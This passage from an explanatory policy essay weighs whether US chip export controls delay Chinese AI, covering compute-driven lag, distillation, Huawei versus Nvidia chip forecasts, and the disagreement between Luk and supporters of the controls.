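If the leaders' computing power grows tenfold a year (an illustrative figure), a lab with a quarter as much trails them by about seven months, and a lab with a twenty-fifth as much trails by about seventeen. A Chinese lab can shorten the lag by concentrating its chips on one big training run, but that leaves fewer for experiments and paying customers.

Another way to shorten it is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. Trivium China reports that the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 2026 increased American anxiety about distillation, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. To the extent that Chinese labs rely on distillation, their models stay close to the frontier partly because American labs keep advancing it.

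The effect of the controls is the difference between China's actual lag and the lag it would have if it could buy chips freely. If China would then trail by two months instead of eight, the controls have added six months. They may also have added nothing, or even shortened the lag if Brookings is right about scarcity. Nobody can observe how China would have done without the controls, but clues such as Liang's complaint and the trouble Chinese companies take to smuggle chips or rent them abroad suggest on balance that the shortage hurts.

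If Huawei's chips delayed a DeepSeek model, that would be one of the few direct examples of the controls hurting Chinese AI, although Beijing's pressure to buy Chinese chips might also have contributed. If Luk is right in his thread that the chips did not cause the delay, the supporters lose that example but still have the broader evidence of a shortage.

Miller (2025), in *US Chip Export Controls and China's AI*, proposes judging the controls by China's chipmaking and its share of the market for AI infrastructure, as well as by the quality of its best model. A country short of chips might train an excellent model and still struggle to serve it to hundreds of millions of users or to equip data centres abroad.

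### Where Luk and the supporters differ

Much of the disagreement between Luk and the supporters of the controls is about time. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* describes the whole policy debate as depending on timelines and predictions. Luk's examples from telecoms and electric cars each span about fifteen years, while Amodei's argument is about 2026 and 2027. Even if China catches up by 2035, as Luk's examples might suggest, the controls could still have done what Amodei wanted. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says that chip controls alone won't prevent China from developing advanced AI. Few supporters of the controls claim otherwise; they want to delay it.

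Luk and the supporters also look at different achievements. In his post on Hua Hong, Luk looked at what Chinese factories can now make, while McGuire and Epoch AI count how much computing power those factories produce. Luk's evidence is better for predicting what China will eventually be able to make, since a company has to make a product once before it can mass-produce it. The amount of computing power produced matters more for AI in the next few years.

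Whether China closes the gap also depends on how fast the frontier moves. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But it expects Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times over the same period. Multiplying the two figures for 2028 gives Nvidia about 100 times Huawei's total compute if Huawei relies on Chinese HBM alone. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

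A new generation of mobile networks arrives about once a decade, so Huawei had years to prepare for each one. Nvidia, by contrast, brings out a new generation of AI chips every year or two. If that pace slowed, because of physical limits or because customers stopped paying for such frequent upgrades, chips would look more like the industries Luk knows best, and his expectation that China will catch up would be much easier to defend.
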